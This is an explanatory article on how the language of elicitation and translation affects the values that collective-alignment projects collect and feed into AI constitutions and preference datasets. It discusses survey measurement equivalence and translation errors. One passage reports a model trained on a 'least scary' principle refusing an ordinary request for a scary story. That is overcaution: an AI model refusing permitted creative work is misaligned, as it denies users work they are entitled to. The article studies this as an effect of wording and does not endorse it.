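# How the Language of Elicitation Shapes Stated Values in Collective Alignment

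## How public input reaches an AI model and where language enters

Collective alignment is the practice of using input from many members of the public to decide how an AI model should behave. AI developers and civic groups ask people to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or to rank its possible replies, then turn the results into texts and data for training. They often do all of this in English, although many of the people whose views they seek would not choose English to talk about what matters to them.

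A researcher might show a woman in Nairobi who speaks Swahili and English a message, in English, that a young man could send to a chatbot. His father has fallen ill and his relatives expect him to move home, but he has a job offer abroad. The researcher would then ask her to rank four possible replies. One puts his duty to his father first, one puts his own plans first, and the other two suggest a compromise. Survey researchers routinely ask about this subject. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the Kenyan part of that international survey, lists an item on whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent.

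She might have ranked the replies differently in Swahili. The Swahili word *ndugu* covers brothers, sisters, cousins and more distant kin, so a translation of "his relatives" might have brought other people to mind. She might have remembered conversations at home instead of conversations at work. A reply that sounds sensible in English might sound cold in Swahili, either because of the language itself or because of the translator's choices. A project in Swahili could also have recruited her neighbour, who reads no English. Choosing a language is a practical decision for anyone who does surveys in Kenya. In the tenth round of Afrobarometer, an African public-opinion survey, 57.3% of the 2,400 Kenyan interviews took place in Swahili and 35.6% in English, according to the World Bank's *Language of interview (Q102)* (2025).

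### Constitutions and preference datasets

Public input usually reaches a model in one of two forms. A constitution is a written set of principles that developers train a model to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new one in January 2026 that explains the reasons behind its values at length, whereas its earlier constitution listed separate principles. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluating models. The October 2026 version, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values.

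A text can shape a model in several ways. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's current training grew out of, the model drafts a response, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten responses. In a further phase, a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and those choices become the signal for more training. Anthropic now also has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations, produce responses in line with its values, and rank possible responses.

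A preference dataset records people's choices between alternative model responses. Each record holds a prompt, two or more candidate responses, and the participant's choice or ranking. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its responses higher. They can also use the choices to test a finished model. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of this general kind. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt, rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion for that prompt is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context.

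A principle expresses people's views in words, so changing the words can change the view it expresses. Wording may also affect a ranking, even though a ranking records only an order, because participants rank particular sentences in a particular language. If those sentences had read differently to a participant, she might have ranked them differently.

### From recruitment to training

A project starts with recruitment. The organisers choose a population, such as the adults of one country or the users of one chatbot, and then find and screen participants. They also decide which languages a person must be able to read to take part. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey whose participants, some of them in Kenya, all had to read English, though they could give their reasons in their native language. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports a study in which an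 AI interviewer heard from the company's own users in 70 languages.

The organisers also have to write the questions, and the language they first write them in is the source language. It also influences the examples and replies that participants see. Projects that collect rules from the public tend to supply a few examples to start people off. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, call these seed statements, and one of theirs says that the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible. Where participants rank replies, a model often writes them. Hitzig and colleagues had a model produce different points of view on the ideal answer and then write responses to match. Participants can only choose among the opinions they are offered, and a model prompted in English may not produce the reply that a Kenyan aunt would give.

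The next step, if a project takes it, is to translate the questions. Someone has to decide who translates, who checks the result, and whether the translator should keep to the wording or adapt examples to local life. A German study of refugees offered its questionnaire in eight languages, but Heinritz (2025), in *Mother Tongue or Non-Native Language?*, had to leave out the items in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, because the translation needed revision during fieldwork and still had problems afterward. If a project skips translation, participants have to translate the questions in their heads as they answer.

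When people answer, the organisers can assign a language, let each participant pick one, or allow participants to switch from question to question. They also decide whether to record which language each participant used. Without that record, nobody can check later whether the language made a difference. Heinritz observes that analysts of multilingual surveys often ignore the language of the answers.

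Unlike rankings, the reasons, comments and proposed rules that participants send back need translation, and the team must decide whether its analysts will work from the originals or only from a version in the team's own language. In projects where participants vote on one another's proposals, translation has to happen while the vote is still open, so that voters who read only English can consider a proposal written in Swahili.

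The team then turns the answers into principles or training data, which takes a lot of editing. Huang and colleagues removed or reworded unclear statements, merged those that overlapped, and rewrote the rest as instructions for comparing responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also combined a statement about truthful answers and one about honest information into a single rule that mentions both qualities. Merging statements is fairly easy when they are in the same language, but an editor who has one in Swahili and another in English must first decide whether the two express the same idea.

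Preference data are handled similarly. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to filter out unclear or irrelevant criteria. For a condensed version of the CoVal dataset, they then rewrote the criteria so that meeting one always counted in a response's favour, merged repeated criteria, and kept at most four per prompt. A filter for unclear writing could remove more criteria from people who write in a second language. The fuller version of CoVal reduces this risk somewhat because it keeps ungrammatical and misspelt criteria if they are usable.

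At the training step, the developer chooses the language of the principles and the practice conversations. It can train mostly in English and rely on the model to generalize to Swahili, or it can prepare material in each language. Training mostly in English is cheaper, but it means that a Swahili speaker's contribution may go from Swahili into English and back again before it reaches her as a user.

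### What happens between question and answer

Besides these decisions by organisers, language can also affect how participants answer. A standard account in survey research, from Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, divides answering into four stages: understanding the question, recalling relevant material, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the answer options. *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) summarises this account along with survey methodologist Emilia Peytcheva's argument that language may affect every stage. On this argument, the risk is greatest for questions about attitudes, norms and values, because such questions can be more sensitive in one culture than in another. The four stages are a simplification, since people skip some and return to others.

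To understand a question, a person interprets its key terms and works out what information it calls for. The woman in Nairobi has to decide whether "duty" covers money, visits, or living in the same house. The nearest Swahili word, *wajibu*, can also mean responsibility and may suggest different obligations. Heinritz argues that reading in a non-native language also takes up more working memory, even for someone who understands it almost as well as her own. Survey items are harder to interpret because they have little surrounding text to clarify their meaning.

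Few people have a settled opinion about a stranger's sick father, so she must next recall something relevant. According to the theory of language-dependent memory, people remember an experience more easily in the language in which it took place. If she nursed a grandparent in a Swahili-speaking household and learned about careers at an English-speaking school, the language of the question could influence what she remembers before she starts to weigh her answer.

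The respondent then forms a judgement. Heinritz argues that people learn most social norms, and much of their emotional vocabulary, along with their mother tongue, so a question in a language learned in the classroom may bring those norms to mind less strongly. A foreign language also makes the task harder, and when a task is hard and little depends on the result, people settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing.

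The last stage has two parts, editing and mapping. In editing, she considers how her answer will look and may adjust it. What looks respectable can depend on the language. Rhee and Yang, in *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, expect this pull toward approved answers to be one of two ways language affects surveys in Kenya. In mapping, she converts her judgement into the format on the screen. "Strongly agree" may sound more forceful in one language than its counterpart does in another. Ranking four replies avoids this problem but doesn't let her report that all four missed the point.

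### Five explanations for one difference

Suppose the organisers run the ranking in both languages, and the Swahili answers favour the father more than the English ones do. It would be natural to conclude that Swahili makes people more dutiful. At least five different things could lie behind the gap, alone or together:

- A selection effect is a difference that arises because different people take part or choose a given language. A café puts out comment cards in English and Swahili, and the English cards complain more about the wifi because office workers pick them up.
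- An interview-language effect is a difference in the answers that the same people would give if someone asked them in another language they know. A bilingual employee fills in the same self-assessment twice and is more modest about her work in one language than in the other.
- A foreign-language effect is a difference in judgement that arises because people are working in a second language instead of their native one. A man who winces at a swear word in his mother tongue finds its equivalent in school French rather funny.
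- A framing effect comes from wording or presentation within a single language. Shoppers prefer the yoghurt marked "95% fat-free" to the one marked "5% fat".
- Measurement equivalence fails when a question does not relate to the underlying value in the same way in every group or language. "Was the food hot?" can be about chilli in English, but a Spanish version with *caliente* is about temperature, so the two sets of answers are not comparable.

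The interview-language effect and the foreign-language effect are the easiest pair to confuse. In the interview-language effect, a language brings to mind the norms associated with it, as Swahili might for someone from a Swahili-speaking home. This could happen even to someone who grew up with both Swahili and English. In the foreign-language effect, a language dulls feeling because the speaker learned it later, so a person who grew up with English and learned Swahili as an adult should show the opposite pattern to someone who learned Swahili first. The two effects are harder to separate in Nairobi because many residents first spoke Kikuyu, Luo or another language at home, which makes both Swahili and English second languages for them.

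Every translation is also a rewording, so it can change how a question is framed. A translator who renders "expect him to move home" as something closer to "need him at home" has changed the appeal, and the same rewording in English might have changed people's answers.

Researchers can remove the selection effect by recruiting bilingual people and randomly assigning the language each person answers in. If the translation is faulty, however, the two groups will still be answering different questions. In *Exploring Language Effects in Crosscultural Survey Research*, Zavala-Rojas therefore tests whether the two versions measure the same thing in the same bilingual person before comparing the answers.

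## How public-input projects have handled language

Since 2023, four large projects have asked members of the public how AI should behave or what they want from it. Anthropic ran the first with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI and CIP each ran their own, and Anthropic interviewed its users for the fourth. Two projects worked in several languages, while the two that produced wording for a constitution or for the Model Spec asked their questions in English.

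| Project | Who took part | Languages | What the answers became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 US adults | English | 75 principles for an experimental model |
| OpenAI's survey (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Questions in English, written reasons in any native language | Changes to the Model Spec, and the CoVal dataset |
| Global Dialogues (since 2024) | 1,000 to 1,200 people a round, in about 70 countries | Seven or eight, with machine translation | An open dataset |
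| Anthropic's interviews (December 2025) | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | 70 | Published findings and internal research |

### How Americans voted on a constitution

Huang and colleagues wanted to train a language model on rules that the American public had chosen. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to say that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Pilot runs without this screening had attracted more spam.

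Participants used a version of Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The published statements are all in English, so an American who reads mainly Spanish would have struggled to take part.

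The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant proposals and anything too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements. They repaired statements instead of deleting them when they could, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users". That edit is harmless, but the rule about bad phrasing, like CoVal's filter for unclear criteria, could disadvantage people who write in a second language.

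To choose among the 275, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts voters into groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. A statement's score is the estimated chance that a member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for the second group:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, which stops a large group from outvoting a small one that strongly objects. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If 95% of one group but only half of the other agree, it falls to 0.475.

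The team took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, so how popular a public proposal had to be depended on the length of that document. They wanted the match because they expected their training code to work best on a document of similar length and density.

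The seed statements also had more influence than the researchers expected. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that their 21 seeds made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. However, nine of the seeds are recognisable in the final constitution, four almost word for word. Participants voted for these statements and might have proposed something similar unprompted, but the phrases came from the research team.

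Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58. The company's list has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds, and a fifth against discriminating on grounds that include language. The public's list mentions neither non-Western people nor language. One seed statement that did not make it into the public's list said that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. Americans can reasonably have their own priorities for a chatbot, but a company that adopted the public's list for users everywhere would have dropped the principles that most directly concern users abroad.

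### From "should" to "choose the response"

The researchers collected participants' statements in the form "The AI should" because participants found that clearer. For the final principles, they rewrote the selected statements as instructions for comparing two responses, nearly always beginning "Choose the response that". They tried to change as few words as possible, but some of the changes affect the meaning.

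One seed statement was that the AI should never provide information "unless it's very confident about its validity". The matching principle turns this prohibition into a comparison by favouring the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence". If both responses contain guesses, the model must still prefer one, and the developers then train on that preference.

One participant said that the chatbot should always identify itself as an AI immediately, another that it should always address itself as an AI without deceiving anyone, and a third that it should always know that it is an AI. The researchers merged these statements into one sentence that kept "always" and "immediately", but dropped both words when they put the sentence into the template. The resulting principle favours the response that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI". A reply that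 mentions this only in its last line could satisfy the principle, even though the first participant asked for it to be immediate.

In a third case, the change came earlier, at the merging step. One person wanted the AI to be able to ask for clarification when unsure, and another wanted it always to ask questions. In the merged version, the AI should ask questions if it is unsure or to better understand what the user needs. This is a sensible compromise, but neither participant proposed it and nobody voted on it.

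The template allows firm prohibitions. Two of the 75 principles add a sentence beginning "Do NOT choose responses", one about methods of self-harm and the other about help with unlawful acts. So the editors could have kept other prohibitions absolute.

Merging statements also changes how much an idea counts. The team reduced ten statements about objectivity to four because repetition would have given the idea extra weight in training. Three people merged the statements independently and then settled their disagreements. If editors in a bilingual project failed to notice that a Swahili statement and an English one made the same point, they would keep both and double its weight. If they wrongly treated two different points as one, they could keep the majority's wording and lose a minority's proposal.

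The principle "Choose the response that is least scary" shows how wording can depart from its likely purpose. Whoever proposed the idea may have meant that AI itself should not frighten people, but the model trained on the principle declined when researchers asked it for a very scary story about death. A second model, trained on Anthropic's constitution, told the story.

The comparison between those two models is a good one because they differed only in their constitutions and shared the same training data, settings and random seed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The researchers picked the conversational examples to bring out differences, and they did not directly measure how closely either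 model followed its principles. Still, the results are decent evidence that the text of a constitution affects a model's behaviour.

The evidence that the public model shares the public's views is weaker. On a test built from American opinion surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

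### English replies, with reasons in any language

OpenAI's 2025 project had roughly 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. Participants could write their explanations in other languages, such as Swahili, but they had to read the responses in English.

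To compare these rankings with its existing rules, OpenAI gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same four responses. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is encouraging, but OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the rules. The figure is also an average over people who read English. It could be just as high or much lower among people who don't, and the survey can't show which because it excluded them.

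OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated one, a reasoning model read the rankings and written reasons, proposed new wording, and checked whether it brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher reviewed the preferences and wrote proposals, and a model then judged whether the participants' reasons supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it. The researcher noticed that some participants wanted the model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

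In both methods, a model had to interpret reasons that people could write in their own languages. Mistakes in interpretation are hard to spot, since the person who wrote the reason is best placed to notice them. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Asking even a few dozen of them "Is this what you wanted?" would have been a useful check, especially for those who wrote in another language.

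#### Whose words carry weight in CoVal

The CoVal dataset, from the same study, shows another way English wording can influence the result. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, but nobody else saw or rated the criteria they added themselves. After cleaning the data, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

They scored a response by adding up the contributions of all the criteria that it met, and then dividing by the highest achievable score. Each contribution is

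mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but with diminishing returns. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 6 contributes 6. The difference is reasonable because 16 opinions are better evidence than one. But a criterion could have 16 raters only if the researchers had supplied it, so the weighting favors their wording over participants' wording. Participants can partly make up for this by rating their own criteria 10.

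The condensed dataset, CoVal-core, narrows the criteria further. For the prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, it keeps four criteria, leaving out both the one about Islamic context and the one against religious commentary. The four call for the response to keep a neutral tone, cite economic advantages, mention gender equality, and use simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their pool, whose members could all read English.

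They also tested whether the scores predict people's choices by asking 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries to rank new responses. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore partly reflect the preferences of people beyond the original participants. Although the test included people from more countries, it doesn't show what would happen with prompts and responses in another language.

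### Translating a conversation as it happens

The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP's) Global Dialogues makes the most ambitious use of translation among these projects. About 1,000 people at a time answer questions on AI, read one another's answers and vote on them. Published accounts differ on the number of languages. CIP's *2024 Annual Report* gives eight for the first pilot, which had 1,200 participants in 68 countries. Banks (2025), writing for Prolific, the company that recruits the participants, gives seven for the regular rounds that followed in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*. The simplest explanation is that CIP used eight languages in the pilot and seven later.

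Before a round, CIP translates the questions with software, and people then adapt the translations to local usage. During the round, participants write in their own language, and Remesh, the company behind the discussion platform, automatically translates each answer for everyone else. According to Remesh's *Multi-Language Conversations*, analysts can also read all the responses in their own language.

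The human check therefore covers the questions but not the live answers that participants vote on. If a woman writes that a son owes his father care, and the software translates "owes" as something closer to "should consider", voters elsewhere may agree with a milder statement than the one she made. Her statement would then appear to have broad international support. A translation that is too strong could make her sound harsh and lose her votes. CIP could find out how often this happens by having bilingual people compare translations of a sample of the most and least popular answers with the originals.

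The practical case for machine translation is still strong. Banks reports that a round takes one to two weeks from question design to preliminary results, compared with three to six months for traditional global research. CIP estimates that the pilot cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as traditional alternatives. If every answer had to wait for a human translator, participants could not hold live discussions, and a project with a small budget might go back to English.

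Prolific sets the sample's quotas by each region's share of the world's population, not by language. If Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's population, 85 of every 1,000 participants come from there, and the region includes Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Burmese speakers. Only seven languages are available worldwide, so many people must use a second language or not take part. Where participants are hard to find, Prolific also accepts people from any country in the region on a first-come, first-served basis, so one well-connected country could fill most of the places.

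In its pilot, CIP found differences of 15% or more between the Global North and the Global South on preserving cultures and on pluralism. One participant feared that AI would make a collectivist culture more individualistic. The regional differences may well be real, but people in different regions also answered in different languages, so some of the differences could come from how a term such as "culture" was translated or from the language in which people were thinking.

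Spoken answers can also be hard to transcribe. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, led one of ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 to try out democratic methods for governing AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the team ran focus groups online and in person, and had trouble transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, all major languages in the Philippines, because speech recognition tools performed unevenly across languages. These tools may have improved since then, but a project would still need to test them on each language it plans to use.

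### One AI interviewer for 70 languages

Anthropic's interviews covered ten times as many languages as a round of Global Dialogues. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. It asked each person a fixed list of questions, plus follow-up questions based on their answers. Claude also did most of the sorting, assigning each person's main hope for AI to one category and marking every concern they raised. A small team of researchers then analysed the results.

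With this approach, people no longer had to read English or choose among replies someone else had written. If an answer was vague, the interviewer could ask what the person meant, which a printed questionnaire can't do. Many people began by talking about productivity but, when pressed, said they really wanted more time with their families.

The sample is wide but uneven, with about 23,000 interviews from North America and about 2,000 from Sub-Saharan Africa. All participants already used Claude, so even those who answered in less common languages had found an AI chatbot worth using.

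Anthropic's article compares regions, countries and occupations, but not languages. It also does not say whether Claude sorted the interviews in their original languages or from English translations. Language might affect some of the regional results. In East Asia, 19% of respondents mainly wanted personal transformation, compared with 14% overall, and 15% mainly wanted financial independence, compared with 10% overall. East Asian respondents often linked money to family duty. For example, one Korean user wanted to be able to pay for their parents' retirement.

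People in East Asia may actually care more about these things. Alternatively, answering in Korean or Japanese may bring family duty to mind, or Claude may categorize a Korean remark about self-improvement differently from its English equivalent. Anthropic could easily test the last possibility by having Claude sort the same interviews in the original and in translation, then counting how often the category changes. It could also compare people from one country who answered in different languages, although those who choose English may differ from the others in other ways.

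### Which answers reached a model's rules

The multilingual projects have had the least direct way to influence the documents that govern models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* presents its results as open data that can be used to inform decisions and build evaluations. Banks reports that AI labs use the data to test how well their models match public values, but no one is required to adopt a rule because participants supported it.

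Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and it tells participants on a help page that it will use their responses for research and to improve its models and services. But the interviews asked about hopes and fears, not proposed rules, and took place only weeks before Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. The 2023 American vote came more than two years before that constitution and produced an experimental model, which the researchers compared with one trained on the company's own principles. So neither exercise gave the public a vote on Claude's current constitution. In November and December 2025, Anthropic also surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI. It plans to extend that survey to other countries, where it will have to choose which languages to use.

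OpenAI's survey had a clearer effect. The company adopted some proposed changes for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It was less likely to adopt proposals that touched the Spec's highest-ranking rules. The opinions of people who read English thus entered the document directly. The Spec's reorganisation in October 2026 makes their influence harder to trace, because changes from 2025 may have been reworded or moved.

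Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, has a constitution called the Swiss AI Charter. According to Digital Watch's *How Multilingual AI Bridges the Gap to Inclusive Access*, its developers trained Apertus on 1,000 languages, although English dominates the data. That may help Apertus answer someone in Romansh, but it would not give Romansh speakers any say over the Charter unless somebody also consulted them in a language they read.

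### What an English requirement does to a sample

OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias. The bias will vary widely between the countries in its survey. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, about 90% of people in the Netherlands said they could hold a conversation in English. In India's 2011 census, only about one person in ten reported English as a first, second or third language. Kenya probably falls in between. Just over a third of the Kenyan interviews in Afrobarometer's tenth round took place in English, though some people who chose Swahili could surely have read an English questionnaire. None of these figures measures reading directly, and the first two are old, but the contrast is large enough to hold even if the figures are somewhat inaccurate.

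The effect on a result depends on two things: how many people the rule excludes, and how differently they would have answered. If p is the share of adults who can read English, the error in an estimate for the whole country is

error = (1 − p) × (support among English readers − support among everyone else)

If 60% of English readers and 40% of other people in both countries preferred the reply that puts the young man's career first, a survey of English readers would overstate support for that reply by an amount that depends on how many people read English. The error would be two percentage points where 90% of people read English, roughly the Dutch figure, and 18 points where 10% do, roughly the Indian figure.

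Recruiting more people does not help if they all have to read English, because the formula does not include the sample size. Letting participants explain themselves in their native language does not help either, because people who can't read the question never reach that step. Balancing the sample by age and gender helps only to the extent that those traits account for the difference in views. In countries where people mostly learn English at school, a sample of English readers will tend to include too many educated people and city dwellers. Recruiting online can skew the sample in the same direction. Some OpenAI-funded teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to approve more of how models behave.

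A requirement like this could also make countries look more alike than they are. English readers in Nairobi, Delhi and Amsterdam may have more schooling and international media in common with one another than their compatriots do. If so, part of the agreement in a 19-country survey would come from how participants were chosen.

How much an English requirement skews a result depends on how differently English readers and everyone else would answer, and for some questions the difference may be close to zero. If both groups gave the same answers about whether a chatbot should admit uncertainty, for example, the requirement would not distort that result. Measuring the difference requires asking people who don't read English, which means translating the question without changing what it measures.

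## When a translated question still measures the same value

To check that the same answer means the same thing in two languages, survey researchers test for measurement equivalence, which they also call measurement invariance. They usually start from a simple model of an answer:

x = τ + λη + ε

The answer, x, is the number a person picks, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The letter η (eta) stands for the strength of the value behind the answer, which nobody can observe directly. The loading, λ (lambda), is how much the answer rises when the value gets one unit stronger. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected answer when η is zero, so a statement that almost anyone would agree with has a high intercept. The error, ε (epsilon), covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad mood or a misread word.

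Translation can change both the intercept and the loading. Suppose a survey measures family duty with the statement "A son should put his father's care before his career". If the translator softens "should put" to "should try to put", more people will agree and the intercept will rise. If the translator picks a word for "care" that most readers take to mean medical treatment, answers will depend less on family duty and more on what people think of hospitals, and the loading will fall.

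### What researchers can compare

Equivalence has three levels, each stricter than the one before. Davidov and De Beuckelaer explain that researchers test for them by fitting the model to all the groups at once, then forcing more and more of it to be equal across groups until it fits the data noticeably worse.

Configural equivalence, the lowest level, means that the same questions cluster together in every group. For example, statements about obedience and custom might form one cluster in both English and Swahili. That suggests both groups hold a similar kind of value, but the questions may still measure it on different scales. Metric equivalence also requires equal loadings. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether family duty rises with age as steeply among Swahili speakers as among English speakers. To compare averages, they need scalar equivalence, which requires equal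 intercepts as well. Real data seldom meet that standard, so many researchers settle for partial equivalence, which requires only two questions per value to match.

Even a small difference in intercepts can change a decision. Take two groups with the same average value, η = 2, and a question about a proposed principle that has a loading of 0.8 in both languages. Its intercept is 2.0 in the English original and 2.4 in the Swahili translation. With enough participants the errors cancel out, and the average scores are:

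English: 2.0 + (0.8 × 2) = 3.6

Swahili: 2.4 + (0.8 × 2) = 4.0

If a developer adopts every principle that scores 3.8 or more, this one passes in Swahili and fails in English, although both groups value it equally. The developer can't detect the mistake from the scores alone, because Swahili speakers would also average 4.0 if the translation were perfect and their average value were 2.5.

Comparisons within one language are safer. If older Swahili speakers score higher than younger ones on the same question, the intercept can't explain the difference because it is the same for both groups.

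To tell a changed intercept from a real difference in values, researchers need several questions about the same value. If Swahili speakers score higher than English speakers on one question and the same on the rest, the translation of that question probably caused the difference. Public-input projects seldom allow this check, because participants vote on each statement separately and organisers tend to treat differently worded versions of the same idea as clutter.

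### How often value questions pass the test

Davidov and De Beuckelaer tested a widely used set of 21 value questions in the European Social Survey, which polls representative samples in many countries every two years. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the questions to measure ten values, among them tradition, conformity, self-direction and benevolence. Each one describes a person, such as a man who tries to follow the customs of his religion or family. Respondents use a six-point scale to rate how much this person is like them.

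The researchers used two rounds of the survey, from 2004–05 and 2006–07, with about 17,000 respondents in each. They chose ten countries or language regions: Great Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Austria, the Netherlands, the French- and Dutch-speaking parts of Belgium, and the French- and German-speaking parts of Switzerland.

Even within a single country, the items could not separate all ten values. Answers about tradition and conformity were so closely related that the researchers had to merge the two. They also merged universalism with benevolence and power with achievement, which left six or seven distinct values in each place. Across all ten places together, the questions reached partial metric equivalence but not partial scalar equivalence. On this evidence, researchers could compare how values relate to other things in each place, but could not safely rank the places by average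 score.

Comparing ten groups at once is a demanding test, so Davidov and De Beuckelaer also compared places in pairs. They used 30 random pairs with different languages and all 16 available pairs with the same language, counting each round separately.

| Values that failed partial scalar equivalence | Different-language pairs (30) | Same-language pairs (16) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 73% | 50% |
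| At least two | 33% | 13% |
| Three or more | 20% | 0% |

In the different-language pairs, hedonism failed most often, but self-direction and the merged value of conformity and tradition also failed often. The question about the young man with a sick father sets self-direction against tradition, so it depends on values that surveys have had trouble comparing across languages.

The results fit the idea that translation harms comparability, but they don't isolate its effect. Places that share a language often share much else, such as a border, television channels or a legal tradition, and any of these could make people read a question alike. Sharing a language also didn't guarantee comparability. The English-speaking and Dutch-speaking pairs always passed, but eight of the 12 comparisons among French-speaking or among German-speaking places failed. The source questionnaire was in English,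 so people in both Germany and Austria, for example, answered a translation. The study therefore compares places that share a language with places that don't, rather than originals with translations.

There are also few pairs, and many share a country, so chance could account for some of the gap between 73% and 50%. Davidov and De Beuckelaer cite an earlier study of one multinational company's employees, in which culture made little difference beyond language. The study's questions passed the full scalar test across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. That makes language a more plausible cause, but its questions were about working conditions, and employees of the same company may be unusually alike.

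The European Social Survey translated its questions much more carefully than most projects do, so a hurried translation of new questions about chatbots would probably do worse.

### How translations go wrong

Some faulty translations are simple mistakes. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, a handbook hosted by the University of Michigan, give examples from the European Social Survey in *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)*. One country's translators read "wealthy" as "healthy", and other countries that shared the language copied the error. Elsewhere "wanting a job" became "waiting for a job". In a question about whether most people can be trusted, a translator replaced "people" with "strangers", whom most of us trust less.

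Errors are harder to catch when the translator has chosen a correct dictionary equivalent. In another European values survey, a Spanish item on loyalty produced odd scores because the Spanish word also suggested sexual faithfulness. Baumgartner and Weijters, in *Methodological issues in cross-cultural research*, describe a case in which Danes seemed far more tolerant of immigrants involved in crime than other Europeans did. The Danish word for crime also covered minor offences such as traffic violations, so Danes who would excuse an immigrant for speeding could appear to excuse burglary too.

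The researchers noticed the Danish problem because the result did not fit how Danes voted. Researchers who ask new questions about chatbots have no election results to check the answers against.

The World Values Survey has similar problems. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, wanted to know how well AI models reproduce the answers people gave to that survey in different countries. They first asked native speakers to compare the English questionnaire with the versions that interviewers had used. The native speakers reported, among other things, that:

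- In Hausa, the word for crime was *ta'addanci*, which means terrorism.
- In Swahili, the word for religion was *imani*, which does not fully imply religion. It is closer to "faith".
- In Vietnamese, a statement that children suffer when their mother works for pay had become one about a mother who spends too much time working.
- In Mandarin, the item on adult children's duty to their parents left out the words "long-term care".

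The Vietnamese change almost certainly makes the statement easier to agree with, because "too much" already implies that something is wrong. A respondent could agree without objecting to mothers having jobs. The Mandarin omission affects what the woman in Nairobi asked about. Someone might accept a duty to visit ageing parents and help them with money, but not a duty to nurse them for years.

These are the judgements of individual readers, and Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that interpreters can disagree about which differences are significant. They also did not measure how much each change affected people's answers. But if a long-running survey has errors like these, projects with a week to prepare their questions should expect some too.

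A well-worded question can also fail because people may follow different conversational habits when they answer. Baumgartner and Weijters describe a study that asked people in Germany and China how satisfied they were with their studies and with their lives. When the question about life came first, the two answers correlated at about 0.5 in both countries. When the question about studies came first, the correlation was 0.78 among Germans and 0.36 among Chinese participants. The Chinese participants probably took more care not to repeat themselves, so they took the question about life to mean everything apart from their studies. A researcher who only asked about studies first might conclude that academic success matters much less to happiness in China.

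### Why survey guidelines prefer a team

For decades, the usual way to check a translation was back-translation. One bilingual person translates the questionnaire, another translates it back into the source language, and the researchers compare the result with the original. The method is popular partly because it lets researchers check a translation they can't read.

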